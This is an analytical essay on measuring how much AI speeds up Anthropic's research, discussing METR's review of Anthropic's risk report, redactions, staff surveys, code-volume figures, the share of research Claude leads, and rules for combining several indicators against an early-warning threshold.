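In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low. METR also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed what it calls an early warning threshold. According to the news report *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR thought the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

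A better decision rule would have made the exact figure less important. If Anthropic had to act once the central estimate passed 2, neither 1.97 nor 1.9 would trigger the duties. If it had to act unless the whole 95 per cent interval lay below 2, METR's result would easily trigger them, and would still do so with an interval of only 1.5 to 2.1. The stricter rule suits an early warning, because taking security measures a few months too soon does much less harm than taking them too late.

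The harder condition to meet is that other people can repeat the calculation. METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

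Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on the day of publication, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its policy.

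The argument about helping competitors deserves some weight, since a faster race would add to the danger that METR was there to assess. But it is more clearly a reason to withhold training methods than to withhold the list of benchmarks, their fitted slopes or the scores of models that Anthropic has already released. Publishing these would let outsiders repeat at least part of the calculation. A second evaluator could also repeat METR's full analysis under the same confidentiality terms.

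### Asking staff and counting code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain isn't the same as the company's.

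The figures of 12 and 1.9 could both be right. Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five spent on people's work and five waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the people 12 times as fast, their part takes 0.42 weeks and the whole project takes 5.42, a speed-up of about 1.85. Making the people infinitely fast would raise the speed-up only to 2, unless AI also helped them choose better experiments and run fewer of them.

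METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey in May, when it reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report. It objected to the sample size, the lack of detail in the questions and how Anthropic had framed them, and cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It concluded that the results provided little information about the overall level of risk.

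Counting code doesn't require asking for anyone's opinion. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a typical engineer at the company merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this "almost certainly" overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) estimated what the increase implies for researchers' total output. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, he found that coding agents alone more than doubled output in every standard economic model he tried. He says that this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

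The assumption about the code is the weak point. When code takes almost no effort to write, engineers ask for things they would previously have done without, such as extra tests and single-use tools. If seven-eighths of the new code is of this kind, the eightfold increase could come with hardly any more research. Kwa's figure also measures researchers' output, which can double without doubling the models' progress, as the ten-week project shows.

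### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company put the share at under 1 per cent in February and 26 per cent in August, and said its own models had made the ratings. Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

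The share of projects that AI leads does not measure how much AI speeds up research. METR heard at Anthropic that AI accelerates research mainly by assisting people, and that fully autonomous contributions are only beginning to matter. A company could therefore double its pace while AI led none of the work. The share can also rise without much acceleration. If people lead 100 projects and the company adds 35 small AI-led ones that it would never have assigned to a person, AI's share rises to 26 per cent (35 of 135), but the first 100 go no faster. Weighting projects by importance would help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

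The share is still useful because it relates to a different danger. When people lead less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. A regulator mainly worried about oversight might reasonably prefer the share to the AECI.

### A portfolio with a rule

Since each measure fails in its own way, a company could use several and agree in advance how to combine them:

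| Measure | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the AECI | Whether scores on checkable tasks rise faster | The scale, the reference period and the mix of tests affect it |
| Success on a fixed sample of real research tasks | Whether progress carries over to actual work | The sample becomes too easy or outdated |
| Trials with and without AI on similar projects | How much of the gain AI causes | Trials are small and short, and people may dislike working without AI |
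| Growth in compute and staff | Whether something other than AI explains the gain | Companies keep the figures secret |
| Share of research that AI leads | How much people still direct | It depends on how the company counts and weights projects |
| Staff surveys | Where people notice a difference | People judge their own speed badly |

The trials would fill the largest gap, because they are the only item on the list that directly compares work done with AI to work done without it. Anthropic could randomly choose some of its smaller projects to go ahead without AI for a few weeks. The result wouldn't apply neatly to the whole company, but it would provide a measurement to compare with METR's 80 per cent.

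A portfolio of measures without a rule for combining them can be worse than a single index, since a company can point to whichever measure looks most reassuring. The rule also affects how often the company concludes that a threshold has been crossed. Suppose five independent measures each have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly signalling a crossing and an 80 per cent chance of correctly signalling one. If one signal is enough, the company will raise a false alarm 41 per cent of the time. If two are required, false alarms fall to 8 per cent, and the company still catches more than 99 per cent of real crossings.

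Those figures assume that the measures' errors are independent. They aren't independent when two benchmark indices are built from overlapping tests, or when a survey and a set of interviews cover the same staff, so the rule should count each such pair as one measure.
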